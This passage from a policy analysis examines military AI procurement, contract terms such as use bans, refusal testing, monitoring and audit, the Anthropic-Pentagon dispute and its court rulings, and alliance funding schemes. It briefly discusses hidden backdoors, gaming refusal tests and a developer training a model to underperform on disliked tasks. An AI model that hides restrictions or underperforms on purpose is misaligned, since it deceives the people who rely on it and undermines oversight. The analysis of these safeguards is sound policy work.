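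When a waiver is justified, the buyer should offer it to all bidders, give a reason in writing and set an end date. A waiver for only one company rewards it for not complying and gives it an advantage over the other bidders. If waivers cluster just before deadlines, or officials keep renewing them for the same requirement, officials have probably lost control of the process. The requirement itself may be a bad one, in which case they should change it openly.

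### What the United States, the United Kingdom and Ukraine have tried

Goussac and Boulanin compare how three countries have tried to buy military AI faster while keeping their commitments to use it responsibly.

| Country | How it buys faster | Safeguards | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Military units order directly from Brave1, an online market with over 1,000 products | Products reportedly need a legal and ethical review before they receive funding or go on sale | How the review works |
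| United States | The 2023 Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using agreements outside the standard regulation | Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons, which also need realistic tests; the department adopted ethical principles in 2020 | How such reviews fit into the shorter timetable |
| United Kingdom | A 2024 procurement model sets a maximum of five years for equipment and three for digital programmes, starting with a basic version | A directive on dependable AI, a responsible officer in each command and a pilot platform for testing models | How the procurement model takes these commitments into account |

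Ukraine has gone furthest in letting military units choose what they buy. Because many units place their own orders, no single official's preference decides whether a company survives. Ukraine's review before market entry could set a minimum standard for every company, but it is hard to judge because its details are mostly unknown. Ukraine's digital ministry also said in 2024 that it did not intend to propose regulation of military AI.

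Britain's AI Model Arena, a test platform, comes closest to rewarding better safeguards. Since November 2025 the defence ministry has used it in a pilot to compare models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A common test lets a careful developer prove its advantage, but it will change what companies build only if the scores also influence contract awards.

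In 2022 the Pentagon planned standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and what happens when a system cannot meet the ethical principles. In a 2026 memo, Hegseth instead ordered standard language that removes limits, and told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

Goussac and Boulanin conclude that it is hard to establish how the three countries apply their commitments during faster procurement. They worked from public documents, interviews and a workshop, and they do not claim that the cases are typical. Their comparison offers ideas for designing procurement rules, but it does not yet show that any of these systems produces safer AI. Their most practical advice is to publish what the military expects before inviting bids, including acceptable error rates, test methods and the documents a supplier must provide.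 A company can then plan for the safeguards from the start and knows that its competitors face the same demands.

### Common floors and the limits of joint commitments

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield studied this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), before there was much of a military market for general AI models. They identified five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety:

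- high trust that others will cooperate
- shared upside, or a large benefit if all cooperate
- low exposure, or a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
- low advantage, or a small gain for a company that breaks ranks
- shared downside, or a bad result for everyone if nobody cooperates

In the example with one winner, a firm that keeps its safeguards while its rival drops them gets 0, and the rival gets 170. Each firm therefore has two reasons to drop its safeguards: to avoid being the one that gets 0 and to gain an advantage if its rival keeps them. Under an equal split, the firm that keeps its safeguards gets 100 and the one that drops them gets 70. A public promise affects only a firm's trust that its rival will keep its safeguards. That is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm does better by dropping its own even if it trusts the other.

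Developers could sign a binding agreement, but competition law limits what they can agree on. US courts treat agreements on prices, or on who will bid, as illegal without examining their effects. For most other agreements, they ask whether the harm to competition outweighs the benefits to competition, and a safety motive is not enough to justify that harm. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that it had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because low bids would lead to unsafe work. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), it ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city of Washington raised their fees.

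A joint promise not to supply models for fully autonomous weapons would not mention prices, so a court would probably be more lenient. It would still be a joint refusal to sell a customer what it wants, and the administration that objects to such limits also runs the Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law. Companies have safer options:

- Each company can announce its own policy, as long as it decides alone.
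- Companies can write a technical standard together through an open standards body. A standard for testing a system is easier to defend than a list of customers or uses to refuse.
- They can jointly ask Congress for a law, since US antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. This works only for safeguards that the government supports.

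Buyers can also cooperate. Allenhöfer expects that if several large buyers adopt similar criteria, manufacturers will apply them to all their products. In the example, suppose allied countries offer another 140 in work and buy only from firms with safeguards. If its rival keeps safeguards, a firm then gets 170 whether it keeps or drops its own, so an allied market larger than 140 would make keeping them worth more. This effect may be weaker for software than for hardware, because a developer can sell a restricted model to one ministry and an unrestricted one to another.

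### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

A statute avoids the antitrust problem and binds every supplier. Rozenshtein argues that only legislation can create limits that survive a change of AI supplier or of president. A statute would also remain binding under the January memo, because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutory requirements and an "any lawful use" clause permits only what the law permits. A new legal limit would therefore apply under every contract with that clause, without renegotiation.

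Congress has already addressed some of this in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. According to the legal research group LawAI, the act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones. The legal publication Lawfare reports that the act also gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis of them. These provisions will help lawmakers see what the military is doing, but they leave most decisions to the Pentagon.

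The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026, in its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions:

- Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and switch to manual control.
- The system must keep records of how it selected targets.
- The existing policy review of autonomous weapons would become law, with specified criteria for testing.
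- The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.
- A repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI could not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also includes much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes that proposal as a way to keep humans in charge of lethal force. The committee did not oppose autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

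The draft would have clear strengths as a common floor. A buyer can check for records and manual control before signing a contract, and the waiver board could no longer waive the review once it was written into law. But the central requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from a Pentagon directive that has never defined it clearly, so the draft's effect would depend heavily on how strictly officials interpret the new details. The draft does not forbid using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than some competing proposals. It would also give the test office more work just as the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

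The House committee's draft was weaker. It told the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, with what the Arms Control Association calls "more deference to the Pentagon". The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

Congress has not finished the act. Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that they still differ. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Senate wants to combine the act with other legislation, including a stopgap budget. The new House text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes regional test hubs,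 changes to an alternative testing route for selected programmes and a pilot on data security for AI systems. The hubs could reduce the cost of meeting a testing requirement, but they would not create one. Until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, developers have little reason to build to the Senate committee's standard.

### Urgent fielding and new entrants

Critics of common minimum safeguards argue that they slow procurement, and that delays can also lead to deaths. Goussac and Boulanin note that in Ukraine, an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy finds countermeasures. A drone that spends six months in testing may be useless by the time it arrives. Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months.

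The other objection is that minimum standards protect established contractors, which can afford lawyers and test engineers. If two companies are equally likely to win a contract worth 200, each can expect 100 on average, and spending 10 to meet a standard before bidding takes a tenth of that. If the contract is worth 20, the same spending takes all of the 10 each can expect, so a small company has no reason to bid. Technology companies have long argued that heavy procedures keep them out of the defence market. They have an interest in saying so, but this example supports their argument when contracts are small.

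Both objections support changing how a floor works more than they support abolishing it. Software that forecasts demand for spare parts does not need the same tests as software that proposes targets. In an emergency, a ministry can field a small number of systems under a temporary waiver open to every supplier, and require the full tests before it places a large order. It can also pay for the tests itself, or provide a shared facility such as the British platform, so that a newcomer doesn't have to risk its own money before winning a contract.

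These procurement rules depend on having enough testers. If the Pentagon cuts its operational test office by two-thirds and keeps the same requirements, companies will probably wait longer for results, and the delay will look like a reason to waive the tests.

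## Writing contract terms on how the military may use AI

Procurement rules influence which developers win military work, and the contract sets what the military may do with their models. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By March 2026 it had ordered Anthropic's models removed from its systems, after the company refused to drop two restrictions on their use. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. These documents and the court records show what such an agreement has to settle and where Anthropic's failed.

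### Permitted uses

A military buyer wants to use a model for every lawful mission, including unforeseen ones, while the developer wants to exclude tasks that the model does badly or that the company considers wrong. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude, Anthropic's family of models, on its GenAI.mil platform and told the company to remove all its restrictions. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's policy for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

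Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each ban. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. A ban based on reliability can end when the model improves, so the contract could forbid using the system to attack targets without a person's approval until the system has met an agreed error rate in a realistic test. The limit would then depend on evidence instead of the developer's opinion of a mission. But the test has to be large, because showing with 95% confidence that a system picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

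The ban on mass surveillance needs a precise definition, because no test result would settle the objection to surveillance. "Mass" could mean a thousand people or a million. A clearer clause would forbid combining the personal records of Americans not named in a warrant or court order, and would list examples of both permitted and forbidden tasks. This precision also helps the buyer. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority ruled for the Pentagon and gave weight to a dispute over whether Anthropic's bans covered an overseas operation that was already under way.

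### Who interprets the limits

OpenAI made its own deal for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It also announced limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Tillipman argues that the two companies' terms differ in who has the authority to interpret them.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | Explicit ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Limits that refer to existing law; since March, a ban on "intentional" use for surveillance |
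| Autonomous weapons | Explicit ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Limits that refer to existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep the power to enforce them | The government |
| Technical control after delivery | None over the models on military systems | Monitoring and filters in the cloud, according to OpenAI |

As the last row shows, Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its stricter wording, while OpenAI says it kept technical means to enforce its own. This is surprising because the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations.

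OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". If that wording works as intended, the Pentagon could not loosen the contract by relaxing its own policy on autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon would still decide how the old policy applies to a new case.

After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March. The new wording, which begins "Consistent with applicable laws", forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The company also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.

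Tillipman finds two weaknesses in this wording. The reference to applicable laws leaves the Pentagon to interpret the ban, and the word "intentionally" narrows it. If an analyst asked a model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts and the answer included profiles of 40 Americans, the Pentagon could argue that it had kept to the contract because nobody set out to monitor them. Anthropic had warned of this kind of case in its own negotiations, saying that Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The amendment therefore leaves unresolved one of the problems that Anthropic's ban was meant to solve.

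The parties could define surveillance to include results that a user should have foreseen. Or they could keep the word "intentionally" but require users to log every profile of an American and delete it unless a lawyer approves keeping it. The military would probably accept the second version more readily, because accidental surveillance would not breach the contract.

The contract also has to settle who decides during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, expected the military to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. No commander could rely on such an arrangement. A better clause would define emergency exceptions in advance, let the military apply them on its own authority, and require a report within, say, 72 hours. If the developer disputes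 the military's reading, a small panel of lawyers with security clearance could decide which reading applies from then on.

### Technical safeguards

Developers also build limits into the technology. They train a model to refuse some requests and can add separate filters that detect and block harmful use. Developers worry that a model without refusals will help with anything, while the buyer fears being refused a lawful request at a bad moment.

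Both worries have some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners so that the agency could use the model for its work. The military mostly used Claude Gov, a separate version whose monitoring system gives prompts a risk score but cannot block them.

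A Pentagon document drafted for OpenAI described "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the Pentagon had proposed the language in a draft and that OpenAI rejected it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later and eventually said that it was not the final version. The Pentagon says that the phrase is in none of its active contracts with OpenAI.

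The public record does not fully show what OpenAI and the government agreed to. Both signed a paper on 6 February agreeing to some version of this amendment, but neither has released the version they say is correct. The section with the same heading in the 27 February contract is entirely redacted. The draft is still good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted.

"Minimal" is also poor drafting, because a model that never refuses anything meets the requirement. A better clause would limit both refusals of lawful requests and help with forbidden ones. The parties could agree on 1,000 lawful military requests and 200 forbidden ones, and accept a model that refuses no more than 5 of the first group and helps with no more than 4 of the second, so a model without safeguards would fail. The military should write most of the lawful requests, since it knows its own work, and keep some of them secret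 so that the developer cannot train the model to pass.

The buyer also needs to know about every restriction in the model. In a March 2026 memo, Michael warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable it during an operation. The government later backed away from the claim about backdoors. Anthropic gave the district court evidence that it could not change or shut down a model once it was on military systems, and the government did not rebut it. A contract can address these concerns by requiring the developer to list all built-in restrictions and forbidding changes to a deployed version until the military has tested the new one.

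This solution does not suit a model that runs in the developer's own cloud. OpenAI says it can update its filters and check independently whether anyone is crossing its limits. That makes its limits easier to enforce than contract terms alone, but it also gives OpenAI more power to interrupt the military's work than Anthropic had. Tillipman asks which provision prevails if a filter blocks something that the "any lawful use" clause allows. The contract should specify this in advance. For example, it could protect a short list of filters from override and let a named senior official switch off any other filter by written order, with a copy to the developer.

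### Sharing information

According to The Intercept, all four of the July 2025 agreements include a two-way exchange of information as well as the sale of software.

| The developers provide | The Pentagon may provide |
|---|---|
| Access to their best language models | Data sets for testing models on military tasks |
| Briefings on how models perform and where the technology is heading | Briefings on missions and threats |
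| Feedback on the Pentagon's AI strategy | Plans for adopting AI |
| Forecasts of the risks of coming models | |

Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join simulated crises with officials. OpenAI's amended contract provides for engineers who can work inside combat commands.

Through this exchange, the military gets early warning of what new models can do, and developers learn which problems are worth solving. But the four companies also help shape the strategy that determines what the Pentagon buys next, an opportunity that companies outside the group do not have. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they forecast the risks of their own products. She told The Intercept that their forecasts so far had offered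 little evidence and tended to emphasise risks that serve their interests, such as an AI arms race.

Khlaaf would rather rely on independent assessment. The contract can support this by requiring developers to submit test data with each forecast, so that government testers can check the forecast. It can also give every qualified bidder the same military test sets and keep staff who advise on strategy out of the company's bids. In return, developers will want protection for trade secrets and, above all, an assurance that nobody will use an honest warning against them. A company that reports that its model is unfit for some task is doing what the risk-forecasting clause requires, but its warning can sound like a refusal to serve.

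### Audit

Audit is the weakest part of the publicly known arrangements. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts to Claude or the risk scores that the monitoring system assigned to them. Without that information, a developer cannot tell whether its customer is keeping the agreement. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

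The military has good reason not to show a supplier its operations, but a developer could check whether its terms are being followed without seeing individual cases. The government could keep the logs, and the Pentagon's inspector general or another auditor with clearance could examine a random sample and every prompt that received a high risk score. The developer would receive only totals, such as 12 flagged cases, with 11 found to be permitted and one found to be a breach. Claude Gov already recorded the scores, so this would have needed little new technology.

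Quarterly totals are much better than annual ones because slow detection makes a breach more tempting. The totals will also be of little use if the Pentagon can easily remove or overrule the auditor.

OpenAI's amended contract includes a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. The two companies may still have oversight rights under their contracts for classified networks, which the government has yet to release.

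### Changes and disputes

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out while they were negotiating an expansion of their work. A buyer wants to add tasks as its needs change, but a developer that signs a logistics contract does not want to be committed to targeting work. The simplest solution is a clause that requires a separate agreement for each new category of use and keeps the existing work going if the parties cannot agree. With such a clause, the Pentagon could have bought AI for the two disputed uses from another supplier and kept Claude for the rest. Contracts also need a rule for some new restrictions, because a developer could otherwise tighten its general usage policy and apply it to a system that soldiers already depend on.

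Under ordinary US defence contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and claim money later. Other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon used for Anthropic's prototype work, are not covered by those rules, so the parties have only the dispute procedure they write themselves. Neither arrangement stops the military from using the AI in a way the supplier disputes while that use is happening.

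A workable procedure needs short deadlines. The programme managers might have two days to settle a disagreement, senior officials another ten, and a neutral person with clearance another thirty. In the meantime, the developer would keep providing everything not in dispute, and the military would suspend the disputed use unless a senior official certified in writing that it was urgent. The government would still make the final decision in an emergency, but the official who signed would be accountable for it. Signing 20 such certificates in a month would suggest that the emergency exception had become routine.

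The parties should also agree that the government will not penalise the developer's other business because of a disagreement over a use restriction. This promise would probably not stop a government from using its statutory security powers, but it would give a court evidence of what both sides considered reasonable when they signed.

### Termination and continuity of service

A military that has built a model into its planning can't replace it overnight. Suppose losing the model suddenly would cost 500 and replacing it in an orderly way would cost 50. If the developer has a 10% chance of leaving, a guaranteed transition cuts the expected cost from 50 to 5. But the developer needs to be able to leave if the buyer ignores the limits, and a right to leave only after six months of prohibited use is worth little.

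One clause can meet both needs by letting either party leave with 180 days' notice. During that time, the service would continue for existing uses, all limits would remain in force and the developer would help with the move to a new supplier. Anthropic and the Pentagon were close to this position. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military off Claude, and President Trump and Hegseth both set a six-month transition. Continuity is also technically easy when the military has a copy of the model on its own systems, because the copy does not change by itself.

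A developer's right to leave may be weak in practice. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude to identify targets in Iran after Hegseth had announced the ban.

### From Anthropic's refusal to the courts

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the "any lawful use" language that his January memo required. According to the district court's account, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The second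 threat implied that the company was essential to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its deal a few hours later. The Pentagon soon reached follow-up agreements with Google and xAI too, and in May it made deals with eight companies.

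Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, but negotiations continued. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A federal district court in California temporarily blocked the measures challenged there in late March, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the conduct of an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

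The final rulings of the two courts reached opposite results on much the same events.

| Issue | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, whatever its motive |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
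| Was the procedure fair? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion stands |

District judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence weak. The government relied entirely on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and instead cited its lack of trust in Anthropic. Lin also noted that officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time, in sensitive work. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but she did not accept that it may order every military contractor to boycott a company.

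Michael said in early September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Three weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the other statute, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read these words neutrally, so openly enforcing a restriction can count as manipulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she believed Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion.

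The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation for speech. Judge Gregory Katsas, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it more work, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. This is a good argument that advocacy alone did not cause the ban, but it explains the ban's original breadth less convincingly. Refusing a contract term is a reason to stop buying from a company, but hardly a reason to cut it off from customers who have nothing to do with the military.

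On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

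### The case against a supplier's veto

Soldiers may die if a tool stops working during an operation. A company's managers do not answer to elected officials, and they lack the classified information they would need to judge a mission. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business.

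This argument is stronger for AI than for aircraft, because a developer can train a model to follow principles that affect its answers in ways the buyer may not notice. An aircraft maker cannot easily build its opinions into its product. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. If several models with different limits work together in one targeting system, a commander may not know whose terms apply.

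The facts of this dispute fit the argument less well. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but he identified nothing the company did to stop it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection. A limit that the buyer knows about when it signs also differs from a veto that the supplier can use at any moment, because a military can plan around the limit by using another product for that task. The argument therefore justifies strict clauses on continuity and disclosure, and a refusal to buy where the limits are unacceptable.

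### The case against punishing a supplier for its limits

A penalty makes it much riskier for a developer to insist on its limits. In the earlier example of a contract worth 200, a developer that wins the work without safeguards is left with 170. If it insists on its limits, it gets 200 unless the buyer rejects it, so insisting is worthwhile as long as the chance of rejection is below 15%. If a rejected developer also loses business with others, that threshold falls.

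| Other business lost after rejection | Highest chance of rejection at which insisting pays |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 200 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, so the last row is plausible for the original boycott. The D.C. Circuit upheld a narrower exclusion, which covers the Pentagon's own contracts and other companies' work for the Pentagon, and is closer to the second row.

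The penalty also discourages honesty. A developer that expects to be punished for stating a restriction openly may say nothing about its model's weaknesses, or train the model to perform badly on tasks the developer dislikes. Either would be worse for the military than a restriction stated in the contract. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising their disputes with the Pentagon, which would leave Congress and other buyers with less information.

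Little evidence so far suggests that other developers have learned to set no limits. OpenAI still says its signed agreement forbids using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. It negotiated that agreement before Hegseth carried out his threat, so the designation cannot explain the terms, although the threat might. The Google and xAI deals came later and would be a better test, but their terms for classified networks are not public.

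### What the dispute shows about contracts

Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed on nearly everything, but Anthropic's limits applied only to its own models, so they protected nobody once the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. A contract can therefore support cooperation between one developer and its government, but maintaining a standard across the market requires a common rule or a statute.

Unlike most parties to a contract, a government can also use powers that the contract did not give it. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer negotiating with the Pentagon has to consider that insisting on a restriction may count as a security risk. Better wording on emergencies or continuity might have removed some of the Pentagon's practical objections, but it would not have helped if Hegseth's real objection was to any limit beyond the law, as his memo suggests.

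The dispute cannot show which kind of limit works better in practice, because there is no public evidence on whether the military complied with Anthropic's bans while they applied or is complying with OpenAI's terms now. It is also a single wartime case, and the administration and the company had criticised each other in public. Another ministry might readily accept the same two bans. OpenAI's contract could become the more useful test because it combines looser wording with stronger technical control, but outsiders would need to see what its "System Oversight" section requires and what the monitoring has found.

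## Structuring funding for joint development

A contract sets terms between one developer and one government. A funder can also create partnerships by paying only parties that work together, whether they are companies, allied states or, more rarely, states that distrust each other.

### A subsidy that needs two signatures

Suppose a system for sorting drone footage costs 100 to develop and is worth 60 to each of two allies. Both can use it no matter who builds it. An ally that builds it alone loses 40, so neither does. If they split the cost, each gains 10, but each would rather let the other pay and keep the full 60. *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Warwick, describes the same prisoner's dilemma with a regional threat in place of the software. The dilemma arises whenever the benefit to each ally is less than the full cost but more than half of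 it.

Now suppose a common fund offers to pay 45% of the cost.

| Rule | Both take part | One builds alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 10 each | −40 for the builder, 60 for the other | Neither builds |
| 45% for any bidder | 32.5 each | 5 for the builder, 60 for the other | One builds and the other free-rides |
| 45% for joint bids only | 32.5 each | −40 for the builder, 60 for the other | Both join |

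The open subsidy cuts the cost to 55, so building alone is now worth 5. But if one ally is going to build, the other gets 60 by staying out and only 32.5 by joining. This is a game of chicken, and both may wait a long time for the other to start. Under the joint rule, an ally that signs a bid is committed only if the other signs too. If either refuses, there is no project, so refusing brings 0 instead of 60.

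The condition attached to the subsidy matters more than the money. Allies that could agree on a joint contract at no cost would each gain 10 from it without any subsidy. But joint work adds costs, such as translation, security paperwork and arguments over design, and the project would fail if these came to more than 10 for each ally. The subsidy raises that limit to 32.5. A small open subsidy can also work better than a large one, because below 40% building alone still loses money, so neither ally will go ahead without a partner.

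If the two allies finance the fund equally, each pays in 22.5 and gains 10, the same as in an unsubsidised joint project. The fund then works like a deposit that an ally recovers only by finding a partner. The subsidy can also be made conditional on safeguards. Since it is worth 22.5 to each partner, each should accept a testing rule that costs it less than that.

### Why large allies pay more than their share

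Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explained in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* why allies contribute too little to a common cause. An alliance that deters an attack protects all its members, however little they paid. Each government therefore stops buying defence when another unit is no longer worth the cost to its own country, ignoring the benefit to the others. The alliance ends up with less defence than its members would like, and the country that values defence most pays a disproportionate share. In the simplest version of their model, the large ally buys all it wants for itself, and the small one then has no reason to buy any.

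They tested this on 1964 data from 14 NATO members. Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of national income on defence (rank correlation 0.49). The United States spent 9% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The pattern reversed for shared facilities such as pipelines and supply depots, where each member paid an agreed percentage of the cost (correlation −0.54).

Olson and Zeckhauser recommend percentage shares as the remedy because these change the price each ally faces. In the example, an ally that pays half the cost gets something worth 60 for 50. But the NATO comparison does not isolate this effect, because smaller members had other reasons to pay. The facilities were all in continental Europe, where they became the property of the host countries and earned them foreign currency.

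In theory, the joint-bid rule also has a weakness. Suppose the project is worth 120 to a large ally and 30 to a small one, and the large ally would gain 20 by building alone, even without a subsidy. The small ally can foresee this, so it prefers a free system worth 30 to a joint bid, which would bring it only 19 even if it paid just a fifth of the subsidised cost.

Unlike deterrence, a trained model can be withheld from allies that don't pay for it, even though it costs almost nothing to copy. If only paying partners receive the model, its updates and the test results, the small ally's payoff is 19 if it joins and 0 if it doesn't, so it joins. This works less well if the large ally uses the model to defend both countries, because the small one then benefits without paying. Exclusion also leaves allies with different systems, which may be a problem when they have to fight together.

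A gentler method is to give each partner a benefit of its own. Olson and Zeckhauser found that allies contribute more when their forces also serve purely national purposes. A funder could let each country adapt a shared model to its own coastline or equipment and keep the adapted version.

### The European Defence Fund

The European Defence Fund (EDF) applies the joint-bid rule on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *The European Defence Fund in detail*, a bid needs a consortium from at least three member states or associated countries, which in practice means at least three separate entities. Two are enough for disruptive technologies. Recipients must be based and managed in the EU or an associated country, and a company controlled by any other country needs approved guarantees.

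The European Defence Fund has about €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027. The European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026) reports that the fund had selected 281 projects by April 2026. The latest 57 projects share €1 billion and involve 634 entities from 26 member states, Norway and Ukraine, according to the European Commission's *EDF 2025 Call Results*.

Some of the AI projects pool resources that developers usually keep to themselves. One project, STORE, is building a shared database of images for training systems that recognise military objects. The European Commission (2025) also planned a "technological challenge" for 2026 on AI that helps troops understand what is happening around them. In such a challenge, several teams build competing systems and a separate organiser tests them all in the same way. The teams can therefore compete on quality, but it is harder for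 any of them to gain by skipping tests.

The fund's regulation also bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes against people. A consortium that wants the grant must accept this limit, though a member state can still develop such a weapon with its own money.

ELIAMEP, a Greek research institute, studied the 224 projects selected up to June 2025 and concluded that the fund had built a dense network of companies across borders. Such a network is to be expected because the fund pays only those with foreign partners, so it is weak evidence that companies have come to prefer working together. A better test would be whether the same partners cooperate again without a grant.

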